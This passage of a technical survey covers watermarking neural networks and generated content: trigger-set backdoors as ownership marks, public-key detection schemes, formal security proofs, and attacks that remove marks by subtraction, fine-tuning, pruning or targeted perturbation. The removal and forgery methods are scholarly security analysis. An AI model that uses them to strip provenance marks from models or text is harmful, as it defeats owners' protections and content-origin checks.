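A copier who offers the model only as an online service can evade detection without changing the weights. The copier only needs to put a lookup table in front of the model that matches the trigger images and returns other labels for them. All other inputs reach the model as before, so accuracy on ordinary inputs does not change. If the owner sends slightly altered triggers, the table must also match similar images, and could then occasionally match an ordinary input.

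When the verifier can inspect the model file, the copier has to retrain the model, using the triggers with new labels alongside some ordinary data. An accurate model without the mark exists, since Adi and colleagues trained one for comparison. Their CIFAR-10 model also learned arbitrary labels for 100 trigger images after its ordinary training, with no loss of accuracy. Teaching the model different labels for the same images is a very similar task, so it is likely to succeed if the copier has enough data. Only an experiment can establish how much is enough.

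### What a public detection key would have to do

Digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the signer can make, suggest a way out. Adelsbach and colleagues list five requirements for a watermark that works in the same way:

- Robustness: nobody can remove the watermark without making the data useless, and ideally the public detection procedure does not weaken this protection.
- Asymmetry: the public key does not enable an attacker to remove the private watermark or reveal where it is.
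- Feasibility: embedding and detection take a practical amount of computing.
- Security: nobody can practically work out the private key from the public key.
- Authenticity: nobody can use the public key to put the watermark into other data.

Hachez and Quisquater, in *Which directions for asymmetric watermarking?*, also ask that anyone be able to run the check offline, without contacting an authority.

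"Security" and "asymmetry" are separate requirements in this list. In most of the designs below, the private key is hard or impossible to derive from the public key, but the public key still helps an attacker remove the mark.

### Publishing part of the key

Hartung and Girod also made the earliest attempt, in 1997, by extending their video watermark. The owner keeps the full sequence p and publishes a second sequence q. On average, one in every n entries of q is copied from p, and the rest are new random 1s and −1s. The public detector works as before, with q in place of p:

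total = q₁v′₁ + q₂v′₂ + … + qₘv′ₘ

Each copied entry contributes α · a, and the contributions of the random entries tend to cancel, so the watermark adds about α · m · a / n to the total, which is n times less than with the full key. The interference from the picture is the same as with the full key and grows only with √m. To make public detection as reliable as private detection, the owner therefore has to spread each bit over n² times as many values, or 100 times as many when n = 10.

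The subtraction argument applies unchanged to q. An attacker reads the bits with q and subtracts b · q at 1/n of the watermark's strength, which brings the public total to zero on average. The owner's private total falls only to 1 − 1/n² of its original value, so for n = 10 the owner still finds 99% of the signal. As Adelsbach and colleagues point out, the owner could then publish a new key from entries not yet revealed, but an attacker could remove the part of the watermark that key reveals just as easily. The scheme also fails the authenticity requirement, because anyone can use q to insert a mark into another video that the public detector will accept.

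Hachez and Quisquater describe a variant that makes some use of this weakness, in which the owner gives each customer a different subset of the key. A customer who removes the part they know leaves a mark that other customers can still detect, and the missing part identifies the culprit. Customers who pool their subsets can remove more of the mark, and enough of them can remove all of it.

Other researchers kept the weighted sum but made the published sequence less like the secret one. In a scheme by Choi and colleagues, which Adelsbach and colleagues review, the owner picks a secret vector u and a matrix A, embeds Au and publishes A⁻ᵀu, where A⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of A. When the detector computes the weighted sum of the marked signal with the published vector as weights, A and its inverse cancel and leave a term proportional to |u|², so the detector finds the mark without knowing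 u. Kim and colleagues instead produced private sequences by shifting the phases of the public sequence's frequencies, with a correlation between public and private sequences of cos(0.5), or about 0.88.

In both cases an attacker can subtract a suitably scaled copy of the published vector and bring the public score to zero. No choice of A can prevent this, because the detector for each bit compares a weighted sum with a threshold. The boundary between acceptance and rejection is therefore flat, and the published vector points along the shortest route to it. In the scheme of Kim and colleagues, about 23% of the private correlation would remain after the subtraction, enough for the owner to detect the mark even though the public no longer can.

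### Comparing a signal with its own transform

A detector does not have to know any part of the watermark if the watermark gives the marked signal a property that ordinary signals lack. Van Schyndel, Tirkel and Svalbe proposed the first such scheme in 1999, based on Legendre sequences, which come from arithmetic with remainders. The Fourier transform, which rewrites a signal as a mixture of waves, leaves a Legendre sequence almost unchanged. Apart from a constant factor, the result is the sequence's complex conjugate. The owner adds such a sequence to the signal, and the detector computes

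c = r · R* / N

where r is the received signal, R* is the conjugate of its Fourier transform and N is its length. An ordinary signal has little correlation with its own transform, so a high value of c indicates the mark. According to Hachez and Quisquater, the detector needs only the length of the sequence. But there are only N − 2 Legendre sequences of length N, so an attacker can try them all, find the one the owner used and subtract it.

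Eggers, Su and Girod (2000), in *Public key watermarking by eigenvectors of linear transforms*, extended the idea to avoid this shortage. The owner publishes a matrix G and embeds one of its eigenvectors, which are vectors that G stretches or shrinks without turning: Gw = λw. The detector computes

c = r · (Gr) / N

If r is the original signal x plus the watermark w, the watermark contributes λ|w|² / N, and a good choice of G keeps the contribution of x close to zero. If only one eigenvector has the stretching factor λ, an attacker can calculate w from G. The owner therefore chooses a matrix with many eigenvectors for the same λ, which protects the embedding key well because the number of candidates for w grows exponentially.

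An eigenvector detector needs a much longer watermark than a symmetric one. Let σ_w and σ_x be the typical size of the watermark's values and of the original's, and let N be the number of values. In a symmetric detector, the watermark raises the score by about (σ_w/σ_x) · √N times the score's chance variation. In an eigenvector detector the factor is only (σ_w/σ_x)² · √N, because the detector multiplies the received signal by a version of itself, so the small watermark enters twice. If the watermark has one hundredth of the original's power (−20 decibels), σ_w/σ_x is 0.1. To raise the score by four times its chance variation, a symmetric watermark then needs 1,600 values and an eigenvector watermark needs 160,000, or 100 times as many. Furon and Duhamel, and Adelsbach and colleagues, both print a factor of about ten for this case, which does not follow from their own formulas. At equal length,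 detection strength falls by a factor of ten, and the length must grow by the square of that factor to make up the loss. Elsewhere, Adelsbach and colleagues give the increase as the square of the data-to-watermark ratio, which agrees with 100 if the ratio refers to amplitudes.

An eigenvector detector would need far more of a network's weights than a verifier who knows τ, because the watermark is small relative to the weights. When the verifier knows τ, a cosine of 0.04 reaches z = 4 with about 9,800 weights. The eigenvector detector would need several million weights carrying a mark of the same relative strength.

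A scheme that Smith and Dodge proposed in 1999 shows why this extra length does not make the watermark secure. The owner splits the signal into two halves and adds the same random sequence to both. The detector multiplies each value in one half by its counterpart in the other and averages the products, so it needs no key. The scheme is an eigenvector watermark in which G swaps the two halves, since swapping two identical sequences leaves the watermark unchanged.

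Call the halves y and y′, and let h = (y + y′)/2 be what they share and g = (y − y′)/2 be how they differ. Then

y · y′ = |h|² − |g|²

Without a watermark, h and g have about the same length and the score is close to zero. The watermark is identical in both halves, so it lengthens only h. With a watermark of one hundredth of the original's power, |h|² is about 2% larger than |g|². An attacker can make them equal again by shrinking h by 1%, without learning the secret sequence. The detector can then no longer detect the watermark. The change is only about 7% as long as the watermark, so nearly all of the owner's sequence remains in the signal.

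In *Is Asymmetric Watermarking Necessary or Sufficient?*, Miller reports that Teddy Furon found an attack of this kind on eigenvector watermarks in general. The attacker subtracts a scaled copy of the part of the signal that lies along some of G's eigenvectors. Miller then describes a more precise version for matrices with orthogonal eigenvectors and positive eigenvalues. For these matrices, the signals that the detector rejects fill an ellipsoid, and an efficient search can find the point inside it that is closest to the marked signal. In Miller's illustration, the attacked signal is closer to the original than the watermarked signal was.

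An attacker can also cancel the watermark's contribution to the score by adding a signal instead of removing the watermark. Suppose G has an eigenvector z, orthogonal to w, with eigenvalue −βλ. Adding z changes the contribution from λ|w|² to λ|w|² − βλ|z|², which is zero if |z| = |w|/√β. With β = 4, the added signal is half as long as the watermark.

Later schemes were designed to block particular attacks. For example, *An Improved Asymmetric Watermarking Scheme Suitable for Copy Protection* (Boato, De Natale and Fontanari, 2006) presents a scheme based on linear algebra as secure against projection attacks. Such security is a narrower property than resistance to every search for a nearby unmarked signal.

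### Recognising the shape of a spectrum

Furon and Duhamel also checked for a statistical property, the shape of the spectrum. A signal's spectrum shows how much of its power lies at each frequency, and white noise has a flat spectrum. The owner generates white noise, passes it through a filter that strengthens some frequencies and weakens others, shuffles the result with a secret permutation and adds it to the content. The detector reverses the shuffling. This scrambles the original content, so its spectrum becomes roughly flat, but it puts the watermark back in order, so the watermark's spectrum regains the shape the filter gave it.

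The detector then tests whether a flat spectrum S₀ or the expected shape S₁ fits better. For each candidate S it computes

U(S) = 2N ∫ [log S(f) + I(f) / S(f)] df

over all frequencies f, where I(f) is the measured spectrum after unshuffling. A smaller U means a better fit, and the detector accepts the signal if U(S₀) − U(S₁) exceeds a threshold. It needs the permutation and the strength of the filter at each frequency, but not the noise that the owner used. That noise can be different for every film, so averaging many films no longer reveals a common watermark, and the owner can replace a compromised watermark without changing the detectors.

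The method again requires longer signals. In tests on a few images, Furon and Duhamel found that their detector still worked after JPEG compression at a quality setting of 10%, while symmetric detectors for the same kind of watermark worked down to 5% or 3%.

An attacker can also use the detection key to identify what to flatten. In the attack Miller describes, the attacker undoes the shuffling, scales the strength of each frequency until the spectrum is nearly flat, then converts the spectrum back and restores the shuffling, all without learning the watermark's random sequence. Miller limits this result to early versions of the method and suggests that later ones may be vulnerable to a search for the nearest spectrum that fails the detection test.

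Furon and Duhamel conceded that someone with the detection key could produce a signal that the detector rejects, but argued that the shuffling makes it impossible to predict how the result will look. An attacker can judge visual quality only before the shuffling and the detector's response only after it. Their paper *Robustness of an asymmetric technique* reports tests in which malicious attacks damaged the signal too much for further use. The shuffling makes removal harder, but an attacker can still try a change, look at the result and adjust it. Hurley, Silvestre and Furon, in *Side-Informed Watermarking Using Nth-Order Polynomial Detectors*, report Furon's more general finding that no asymmetric scheme proposed by then was fully secure in the public-key sense, because someone who knew the whole detection process could remove the mark while preserving the quality of the content.

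Furon and Duhamel's main estimate of security assumes that the detection key stays secret. They calculate that an attacker would need about 2^(L−46) years to find the permutation if a key of L bits generates it and each trial takes a microsecond. This estimate suits a sealed chip in a DVD player, but it does not apply to a verifier who has received the permutation to run the test. Hurley and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own detectors, which multiply more than two values together. They also protect the mark with a permutation that embedder and detector share, so they describe the scheme as "not truly asymmetric".

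### Hiding the embedding key and protecting the watermark

In *Cryptography Meets Watermarking*, Adelsbach, Katzenbeisser and Sadeghi concluded that attackers had broken most asymmetric schemes, and turned to zero-knowledge proofs instead. In their 2005 survey, Adelsbach and colleagues went further and argued that nearly all asymmetric schemes "failed to use asymmetry to increase security".

A detector divides all possible signals into a region it accepts and a region it rejects. To embed a watermark, the owner moves a signal from the rejected region to a nearby point in the accepted one. The sequence the owner adds only records that move, and the owner could have chosen many others. On this view, the designers had hidden a random choice that nobody needed to know, and the real key is the description of the accepted region. For an eigenvector watermark, that description is the matrix G, which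 the owner and the public both have. In Smith and Dodge's scheme, the owner's key and the public key are both empty.

The survey notes one advantage of these schemes. A region defined by a matrix has about N² parameters, compared with N for a weighted sum, so someone who can only query a sealed detector needs more queries to work out the region's shape. Publishing the detector's key removes this advantage.

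Removal is the same task as embedding in the opposite direction, from the accepted region to a nearby point in the rejected one. A public watermark therefore has to make one direction much easier than the other. Making the boundary more complicated hinders the owner as well as the attacker. Adelsbach and colleagues consider three ways to separate the two:

- The owner aims for a simple region that lies inside the detector's larger and more intricate one. One proposal used fractals to draw the outer boundary. But the outer region cannot be much larger than the inner one without raising the risk of false positives, so an attacker can get by with a rough estimate of its shape.
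- The owner and the detector have different descriptions of the same region. The public description makes it easy to test a point but hard to find a way out, while the private one makes it easy to find a way in. The survey knew of no algorithm that achieved this.
- The region is easy to enter and hard to leave even for someone who knows everything about it. The owner would then need no secrets at all. The survey doubted that this was feasible.

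Miller had imagined how the last of these might work. Suppose the detector's score is a smooth landscape in which ordinary signals lie below the threshold, while every hilltop and nearly every hollow lies above it. The owner embeds the watermark by climbing from an ordinary signal to the nearest hilltop. An attacker who walks downhill from there will probably end up in a hollow that is still above the threshold. Miller knew of no function with these properties and offered the picture only to show that a public watermark might not need a secret embedding key.

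His paper thus separates hiding the embedding key from protecting the watermark, two goals that earlier work had treated as one. Hiding the key means that nobody can work out from the detector what the owner added, which eigenvector and spectrum watermarks largely achieved. Protecting the watermark requires either that the nearest unmarked signal be unacceptably far from the marked one or that finding a nearby unmarked signal be computationally infeasible. Having a separate detection key does not guarantee either condition.

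Both conditions also apply to neural networks, with accuracy in place of picture quality. A copier who can run the detector on the weights can search for the nearest set of weights that the detector rejects, while checking the model's accuracy on test data. The search is the same whether or not the detection key reveals how the owner trained the model. Miller therefore advised designers to start with a detector that withstands this search, and only then ask whether embedding requires a secret.

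## Formal definitions and proofs of public verification

To prove a watermark secure, a designer has to state what the attacker knows and may do, and what counts as a successful attack. Adi and colleagues did this for neural networks in the 2018 paper that introduced their trigger set. They proved their scheme secure when a trusted party runs the check, then sketched an extension to verifiers the owner does not trust.

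### Two keys, both needed for detection

Their framework has the three algorithms described earlier, with two keys in place of one:

- KeyGen() → (mk, vk), which produces a secret marking key mk and a public verification key vk;
- Mark(M, mk) → M̂;
- Verify(mk, vk, M) → 1 or 0.

The marking key contains the trigger images, their labels and the random strings that open the commitments. The verification key contains only the commitments, one for each image and one for each label.

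Verify takes mk as an input as well as the verification key, vk, so vk does not work like the public key of a digital signature. Someone who has only vk holds 200 sealed values and cannot test any model with them. Publishing vk proves that the owner chose the triggers before a certain date, but it does not make the scheme publicly verifiable. The meaning of "verification key" also varies between papers. In *DeepTracer* (2025), a later trigger-set watermark built on the same three algorithms, the verification key consists of the trigger samples and labels, so publishing it would reveal the secret.

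Adi and colleagues call a scheme privately verifiable if the owner can convince a third party by running Verify, provided that this party is honest and does not release the keys. A publicly verifiable scheme needs a further protocol, PVerify, between the owner and a verifier. The owner's inputs are mk, vk and the suspect model, while the verifier has only vk and the model. The result must agree with Verify except with negligible probability, and the owner must be able to use the same vk in many proofs. (A negligible probability shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial as the keys get longer.)

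### Three games

Cryptographers often define security through a game between an attacker and the scheme. The scheme is secure if no efficient algorithm wins with more than negligible probability. Besides requiring that the watermark preserve accuracy, Adi and colleagues set three games:

- Unremovability: the attacker receives the watermarked model, vk and the correct label for any input they ask about. They win if they produce a model about as accurate as the original that Verify rejects.
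- Unforgeability: the attacker receives the same things and produces a model and a marking key. They win if Verify accepts that model and key together with the owner's vk.
- Non-trivial ownership: the attacker produces both keys before the owner trains the model. They win if Verify accepts the owner's model with the attacker's keys.

None of these games covers a cheat who studies a finished model and then makes a new key pair to fit it. Unforgeability concerns only claims under the owner's vk, and non-trivial ownership concerns only keys that predate the model. Adi and colleagues address this attack outside the games by requiring claimants to publish vk on a time-stamped bulletin board, such as a blockchain, before anyone runs Verify. They also leave piracy out of the theory. A pirate who trains a second trigger set into a copied model has a working key for that copy, so the verifier has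 to compare dates to decide who came first.

### What Theorem 1 proves

Theorem 1 states that the scheme is a privately verifiable watermark if secure commitments and "strong" backdoors exist and the set of meaningful inputs is large enough. The proof covers the games one at a time.

To win the unforgeability game, an attacker must open commitments that the owner made. Because a commitment hides its content, the attacker's opening would almost certainly differ from the owner's. The same commitment would then have two different openings, which a secure commitment scheme rules out.

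In the non-trivial ownership game, the attacker commits to triggers and labels in advance, and Verify accepts only wrong labels. An accurate model labels ordinary images correctly, so it rarely outputs the wrong labels the attacker committed to. For meaningless images, the proof assumes that the model's outputs are random, but real networks' outputs may not be. An honest owner draws the labels at random and so doesn't depend on this assumption, but an attacker can choose them. If many networks classify an abstract pattern as "automobile", an attacker can commit to that pattern and label before the owner's model exists.

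The proof of unremovability first shows that vk does not help the attacker. It replaces the owner's commitments one by one with commitments to an unrelated trigger set. Because commitments hide their contents, these replacements do not noticeably change the attacker's success rate, individually or together. An attacker who can remove the watermark with the real vk can therefore also remove it with one unrelated to the watermark. This would give an algorithm that removes a backdoor using only the model and correctly labelled data, and the proof assumes that no such algorithm exists.

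### The assumption behind the theorem

A strong backdoor has two properties. First, independently chosen trigger sets almost never overlap. Second, the backdoor is persistent, which means that if an algorithm can remove it in time t, without knowing the triggers, and leave an accurate model, then the same algorithm can turn any other model, even a useless one, into an accurate model in time t. An attacker who has the watermarked model therefore has no head start over training from scratch.

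The theorem depends heavily on the persistency assumption. The commitments ensure that publishing vk does no harm, but the proof assumes resistance to removal rather than deriving it from anything known about neural networks. There is also reason to doubt the assumption. A short round of fine-tuning produces a good model because it starts from one, and would produce a poor model if it started from random weights. If any such procedure erases the triggers, the assumption is false. Only removal experiments can show how often this happens, and Adi and colleagues supported the assumption with fine-tuning tests.

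The printed definition also leaves a gap, because it covers only attackers who restore the correct label on at least a fraction 1 − ε of the triggers, while Verify rejects a model once more than a fraction ε of them lose the owner's label. With 100 triggers and ε = 0.1, an attacker who repairs between 11 and 89 of them wins the game but is not covered by the definition. A stronger version of persistency would close the gap, but real networks would be less likely to satisfy it.

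The theorem also needs a time limit that is not part of the game. The game allows any efficient algorithm, including training, so an attacker with a supply of correct labels could win by training a new model without the watermark. Adi and colleagues acknowledge this, and their proof considers only attackers who have far less time than training takes. If persistency holds, the theorem therefore shows that removing the watermark takes about as long as retraining. That would satisfy most owners, since a thief who has to spend that long gains little from the theft. But the proof assumes an attacker with unlimited labels and little time, while many real copiers have enough computing power but too few labelled examples. Adi and colleagues mention limiting the labels instead, but prove nothing for that case.

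### Releasing one backdoor per check

A private check discloses the triggers, and Adi and colleagues propose two remedies. The simpler one is to embed many backdoors at the start and release a different one for each check. Because they draw each backdoor's images and labels at random, releasing one gives no information about the others. They add that owners could use the same approach with the weight watermark of Uchida and colleagues.

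The model's capacity limits the number of checks, because the network has to memorise every trigger and its accuracy eventually suffers. Adi and colleagues give no figure for this limit, so what follows is a rough estimate. A ten-class model needs 44 triggers per check to meet the 2⁻⁸⁰ standard, so 1,000 checks would take 44,000 triggers, almost as many as the 50,000 images in the CIFAR-10 training set. Ten or twenty backdoors might be enough for a series of court cases, but not for a marketplace where every buyer wants to run the test. If anyone may request a check, a copier can also use up the backdoors by making repeated requests.

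### Proving detection without showing the triggers

Adi and colleagues use zero-knowledge proofs to allow unlimited checks. They define secrecy through simulation, which requires that someone who knows only the model, vk and the verdict can fabricate a record of the exchange that looks just like a real one. If this is possible, the real exchange reveals nothing about the triggers beyond what the model, vk and the verdict already reveal.

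The obvious plan is to prove in zero knowledge that Verify accepts. Verify has three steps:

1. Check that every trigger's label is wrong.
2. Check that the triggers and labels open the commitments in vk.
3. Check that the model gives the owner's label for all but a fraction ε of the triggers.

The last two steps are ordinary computations, so the parties can write them as a circuit and prove them. Step 1 compares each label with the one a human would give, and no known circuit computes human judgment exactly. Someone would have to look at the images, which would reveal them. The verifier cannot skip this step, because a cheat could then commit to 100 photographs of dogs labelled "dog", and every good classifier would pass the other two steps.

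To get round this, Adi and colleagues use a technique called cut-and-choose, in which the owner reveals a random part of the secret to show that the rest is probably sound. For a security level n, it works as follows:

1. The owner draws ℓ = 4n triggers with labels and commits to all of them.
2. The owner applies a hash function to the full list of commitments to get a string of ℓ bits, one for each trigger.
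3. The owner opens every trigger whose bit is 1, about 2n of them, and publishes the images and labels. Anyone can look at them and confirm that the labels are wrong.
4. The owner trains the model on the remaining triggers, about 2n, and keeps them secret.

In an interactive version, the verifier would choose which triggers to open. Here the hash determines the choice, because the owner cannot predict its output before fixing the commitments, and any later verifier can recompute it.

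Each correctly labelled pair that a cheat includes has an even chance of being opened, so k such pairs all stay unopened with probability 2⁻ᵏ. With n = 80, the owner makes 320 pairs, opens about 160 and keeps about 160. The chance that 80 correctly labelled pairs all stay unopened is at most 2⁻⁸⁰. A cheat can keep making new commitments until the hash leaves these pairs unopened, but even a trillion attempts would raise the chance only to about 2⁻⁴⁰.

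To test a model, the verifier recomputes the hash and checks the published pairs. The owner then proves in zero knowledge that the secret pairs open the remaining commitments and that the model matches enough of those pairs.

The price is a weaker guarantee. In the example with n = 80, ε = 0.1 allows 16 misses among 160 secret triggers. Up to 80 of these may be correctly labelled pairs, which any good model gets right. All 16 misses could therefore fall on the 80 genuine triggers, which is 20% of them, or 2ε. In general, the guarantee for the genuine triggers is

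ε · (ℓ/2) / (ℓ/2 − n)

With ℓ = 16n this falls to about 1.14ε, but the owner then has 640 secret triggers to embed and prove instead of 160.

The weaker guarantee barely raises the chance that an unrelated model passes by luck. By the Hoeffding bound used earlier, a ten-class model matches at least 64 of 80 random labels with probability below 2⁻¹¹². But this bound assumes random labels, and cut-and-choose shows only that most of the secret labels are wrong. For an abstract image, any label counts as wrong, including the one that most networks would give. A cheat who finds abstract images that most networks label the same way can therefore use those labels, publish half of the images and still pass.

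The verifier also needs the suspect model itself to build the circuit. This version therefore loses one of the main advantages of trigger sets, which normally require only black-box access. Adi and colleagues left a practically efficient proof as an open problem, and the amount of computation later prototypes need depends heavily on model size.

A proof of detection guarantees that the verdict was correctly computed. *PVMark* defines public verifiability in the same way, as the ability of any third party to check the integrity of the detection result. Neither the guarantee nor the definition limits what an attacker can learn from many correct verdicts.

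### Attackers who may use the detector

Cryptographers had already studied that problem in watermarks for computer programs, mostly programs that compute pseudorandom functions. These functions use a secret key to turn inputs into outputs that look random to anyone without the key. In *Watermarking Cryptographic Capabilities* (2015; STOC 2016), Cohen, Holmgren and colleagues constructed a scheme with a secret marking key and a public detection key. An attacker who has the marked program cannot produce an unmarked one that computes the function correctly on even a small fraction of inputs.

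Cohen and colleagues' proof assumes indistinguishability obfuscation, a method of scrambling programs so that the scrambled versions of any two equally long programs with the same behaviour look alike. Under this assumption, a marked program cannot behave exactly like the original, because an attacker could then scramble it and nobody could tell the result from a scrambled copy of the original. They therefore let the marked program err on a negligible share of inputs, too few for a user to notice.

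*Public-Key Watermarking Schemes for Pseudorandom Functions*, by Yang, Yu and colleagues, presents a simplified scheme that makes detection public without making removal easy. The owner picks an input x*, records the function's output y* on that input, and "punctures" the key, producing a version that works on every input except x* and gives no usable information about y*. The marked program uses this punctured key. The owner publishes x* and z* = f(y*), where f is a one-way function (easy to compute but infeasible to reverse). Anyone can then test a program C by computing f(C(x*)). The program is marked if the result differs from z*.

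The mark's location is public, but to remove the mark an attacker has to make the program return y* at x*, and neither the punctured key nor z* reveals y*. In the full scheme, Yang and colleagues add a component that lets the detector recover the published hint from the program's code. The result resembles a design that Adelsbach and colleagues had described but thought unlikely to be feasible, in which a region of marked objects is easy to enter and hard to leave, even for someone who knows everything about the region.

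A trigger set gives no such protection, because the owner of a classifier marks it by adding an unusual answer, which a copier who knows the trigger can replace with any other label. The owner of a pseudorandom function instead deletes a value that nobody else can restore. Cohen and colleagues proved that no scheme can watermark a learnable function, because an attacker could learn the function from its outputs and write a new, unmarked program. *Watermarking PRFs under Standard Assumptions*, by Quach, Wichs and Zirdelis, gives this as the reason to work on cryptographic programs rather than, for example, tax software. Neural networks are produced by learning, so the proofs for cryptographic programs do not carry over to them. The time limit in Theorem 1 reflects the same obstacle.

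The way cryptographers model the attacker does carry over. An attacker with "extraction queries" may submit any program to the detector and see the result. Quach and colleagues consider it hard to justify a definition that excludes these queries, since owners use detectors on programs that an adversary may have built.

Such queries completely broke a scheme from 2017 in which both marking and detection need a secret key. Kim and Wu, in *Watermarking PRFs from Lattices via Extractable PRFs*, explain the attack as a binary search. The marked program gives a special output at one hidden input. The attacker alters the program on half of all inputs and submits it to the detector, which still finds the mark only if the hidden input is in the unaltered half. Each query halves the remaining possibilities, so for 128-bit inputs the attacker finds the hidden input after about 128 queries and can then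 change the program's output there.

Kim and Wu block this search with a detector that first recovers the original function's key from the submitted program and outputs "unmarked" unless the program and the original function agree almost everywhere. Heavily altered programs are then always declared unmarked, and an attacker who submits a lightly altered one can rule out only a tiny share of inputs. Quach and colleagues instead encrypt the punctured point and its correct value and store them in the function's output. An attacker can use a query to test a guess at the missing value, but there are far too many possible values to try. A drawback of their scheme is that the authority with the detection key can tell every function in the family from a random one, even unmarked ones.

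The table compares these schemes. The figures for Quach and colleagues and for Kim and Wu refer to the versions that embed a message. "Lattice problems" are problems about regular grids in many dimensions, which cryptographers widely believe are hard to solve.

| Scheme | Who can mark | Who can detect | Share of outputs an attacker may change | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Key holder | Anyone | Just under half | Indistinguishability obfuscation |
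| Quach and colleagues | Anyone | Key holder | Just under half | Lattice problems |
| Kim and Wu | Anyone | Key holder | Just under half | Lattice problems |
| Yang and colleagues, mark only | Anyone | Anyone | Negligible | Lattice problems |
| Yang and colleagues, mark only | Anyone | Anyone | Just under a sixth | Lattice problems and the security of an encryption scheme that encrypts its own key |

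Yang and colleagues thus achieved both public marking and public detection, but their scheme with the weakest assumptions tolerates only negligible changes. A fine-tuned classifier can easily differ from the original on 1% of inputs, which is far more than a negligible fraction. Yang and colleagues also left unforgeability open. If anyone can add a mark, a mark alone does not show who made the program.

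Under public verification, an attacker can always make extraction queries, either by running the detector or by asking for proofs. But in the unremovability game of Adi and colleagues, the attacker never sees a verdict. Adding zero-knowledge proofs to Theorem 1 therefore does not prove that the watermark survives public use, because these proofs hide everything except the verdict, and an attacker can run the binary search with verdicts alone.

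A copier could try a similar search on a trigger set by changing the model's answers in one region of the input space at a time and checking whether the verdict flips. Finding a region that contains more than a fraction ε of the triggers and few ordinary inputs would be enough, even if the copier did not find the individual triggers.

### Two-key watermarks for images and text

Signatures can separate the ability to create a mark from the ability to check it. To watermark a model, *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* attaches a signature-checking circuit to it, so that only the holder of the signing key can make inputs that trigger the watermark. The most developed theory, however, concerns marks in generated images and text. These marks show which source produced a piece of content, but not who owns a copied model.

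An ordinary signature fails if a single bit of the signed content changes, while a useful watermark has to survive compression or editing. Fu and colleagues describe this as a tension between cryptographic authenticity and robustness. Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025), in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, tried to resolve it for images by signing an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the image and that should stay nearly the same under ordinary changes. The owner signs the embedding and hides it and the signature in the image with an existing watermarking method. Anyone can then check the image by extracting the hidden data, verifying the signature with the public key and comparing the signed embedding with one newly computed from the image.

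They prove that this works given a secure signature scheme, a hidden watermark that can hold the data, and an embedding under which nobody can find two different-looking images that match. The resulting watermark survives any change that both the hidden watermark and the embedding survive.

No available embedding meets this condition in practice. Fairoze and colleagues tested several leading image models by checking whether the embeddings of an image and its altered copy were more similar than those of two different images. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. The best version of SSCD scored 0.986. After an attack that changed each colour value by at most 4 parts in 255, it scored 0.057, which means that the embeddings of different images were nearly always more similar than those of an image and its altered copy. DINOv2 was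 more robust, but an attacker could efficiently break every model they tested.

Limited capacity is a smaller problem. The watermark has to hold both the embedding and a signature, and even a compact signature takes at least 384 bits at the usual security level. TrustMark, the publicly available watermark that Fairoze and colleagues considered, holds at most about 200 bits. They expect capacities to grow, and the owner could also store the data in a public database and hide only a reference to it. Their proof does not cover deliberate removal, and they say no known scheme prevents it when the attacker has full access to the detector.

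For text, *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) avoids the fragile embedding by using a property-preserving hash, a short digest h(y) of a text y from which anyone can compute whether y is close to another text. Unlike the image embeddings, the hash comes with a proof that an efficient attacker who knows the hash function cannot find texts for which this comparison is wrong.

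To make a "robust signature" of a text y, the owner signs its digest h(y) with an ordinary signature scheme and publishes the digest and signature together. A verifier with a candidate text checks the signature and uses the digest to test whether the candidate is close to y. The language model produces text in blocks, and each block carries a hidden robust signature of the one before it. If someone changes a few symbols in a block, it is still close enough to the original to verify, whereas an ordinary signature of the block would fail.

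An efficient attacker who has the public key cannot defeat detection with a small edit, or pass off as the model's own any text that differs substantially from everything the model wrote. As a small exception, the protection against forgery does not cover the last block of a passage. Lin and colleagues build robust signatures from standard hash functions and signatures. The hidden channel in the public-key version also requires text with enough randomness to carry the data, and its proof treats a hash function as perfectly random.

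These guarantees cover only substitutions. If someone inserts a word in the middle of a block, the symbols after it shift, and two nearly identical passages can be measured as far apart. The public-key version also tolerates a smaller share of changed symbols as the blocks get longer. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may miss many removal attacks, and they expect a version for insertions and deletions to be achievable. For images, suitable hashes exist under a recent and less tested assumption, but they may be too slow or too large to use.

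Applying robust signatures to copied models would require a measure of distance under which every useful copy is close to the original. Counting changed weights would not work, since fine-tuning or reordering the filters can change nearly every weight while leaving the copy useful.

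## Experiments on removal, false claims and signed watermarks

Adi and colleagues proved their watermark secure on the assumption that removing a backdoor takes about as long as training a new model. Experiments support this assumption for some watermarks and attacks and contradict it for others. In most of these experiments, the attacker has the model and some data but not the key. The results are still a lower bound on what an attacker can do under public verification, because a verifier who has learned the key can also use every attack that works without it.

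### Removal by an attacker without the key

Adi and colleagues tested fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They gave the attacker as much training data and as many epochs (passes through the data) as the owner had used. The attacker updated either the last layer or the whole network, and in half the tests first replaced the last layer with random weights. Networks that had learned the triggers from the start of training kept about the same trigger accuracy under all four procedures. Networks that had learned them later did worse, and their trigger accuracy fell sharply on CIFAR-100 when the attacker replaced the last layer and then updated the whole network.

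This attacker has plenty of data but does not try to find the watermark. Fine-tuning on ordinary pictures provides little training signal to change a network's outputs on abstract ones. Later attacks use less data and target the triggers.

*SEW* (2026) divides removal attacks into two groups. In model extraction, the attacker sends many queries to the model and trains a new one on the answers. In model modification, the attacker has the weights and edits them by fine-tuning or by pruning, which deletes neurons. Modification requires much less data, and according to *SEW* a small set of clean examples can be enough to remove a trigger-set watermark. *An Information Asymmetry Game for Trigger-based DNN Model Watermarking* (2025) explains why pruning can work. The response to triggers usually depends on a small group of neurons, while ordinary accuracy depends on many, so deleting the right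 group weakens the watermark with little loss of accuracy. It is difficult for the attacker to find that group without knowing the triggers.

Some owners make removal harder by entangling the watermark with the main task, so that the network processes triggers and ordinary inputs in similar ways. In *Class-feature Watermark*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) measure entanglement by computing the cosine between the network's internal activity on the two kinds of input in each layer and taking the smallest value. Entangled watermarks tend to survive model extraction, because a copier who trains on the model's answers to ordinary inputs also picks up its behaviour on triggers. Xiao and colleagues also prove, for simple fully connected networks, that high entanglement guarantees a high score on a measure that earlier research had linked to resistance to removal.

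They then removed several such watermarks with a new attack. Owners usually make a trigger by adding a pattern to an ordinary image and giving it a new label, so the network has to learn a boundary between the image and its altered copy. The attack targets this boundary:

1. The attacker collects a small set of ordinary images with correct labels.
2. They change some of the images strongly, in the direction that most increases the model's error, and label these copies at random.
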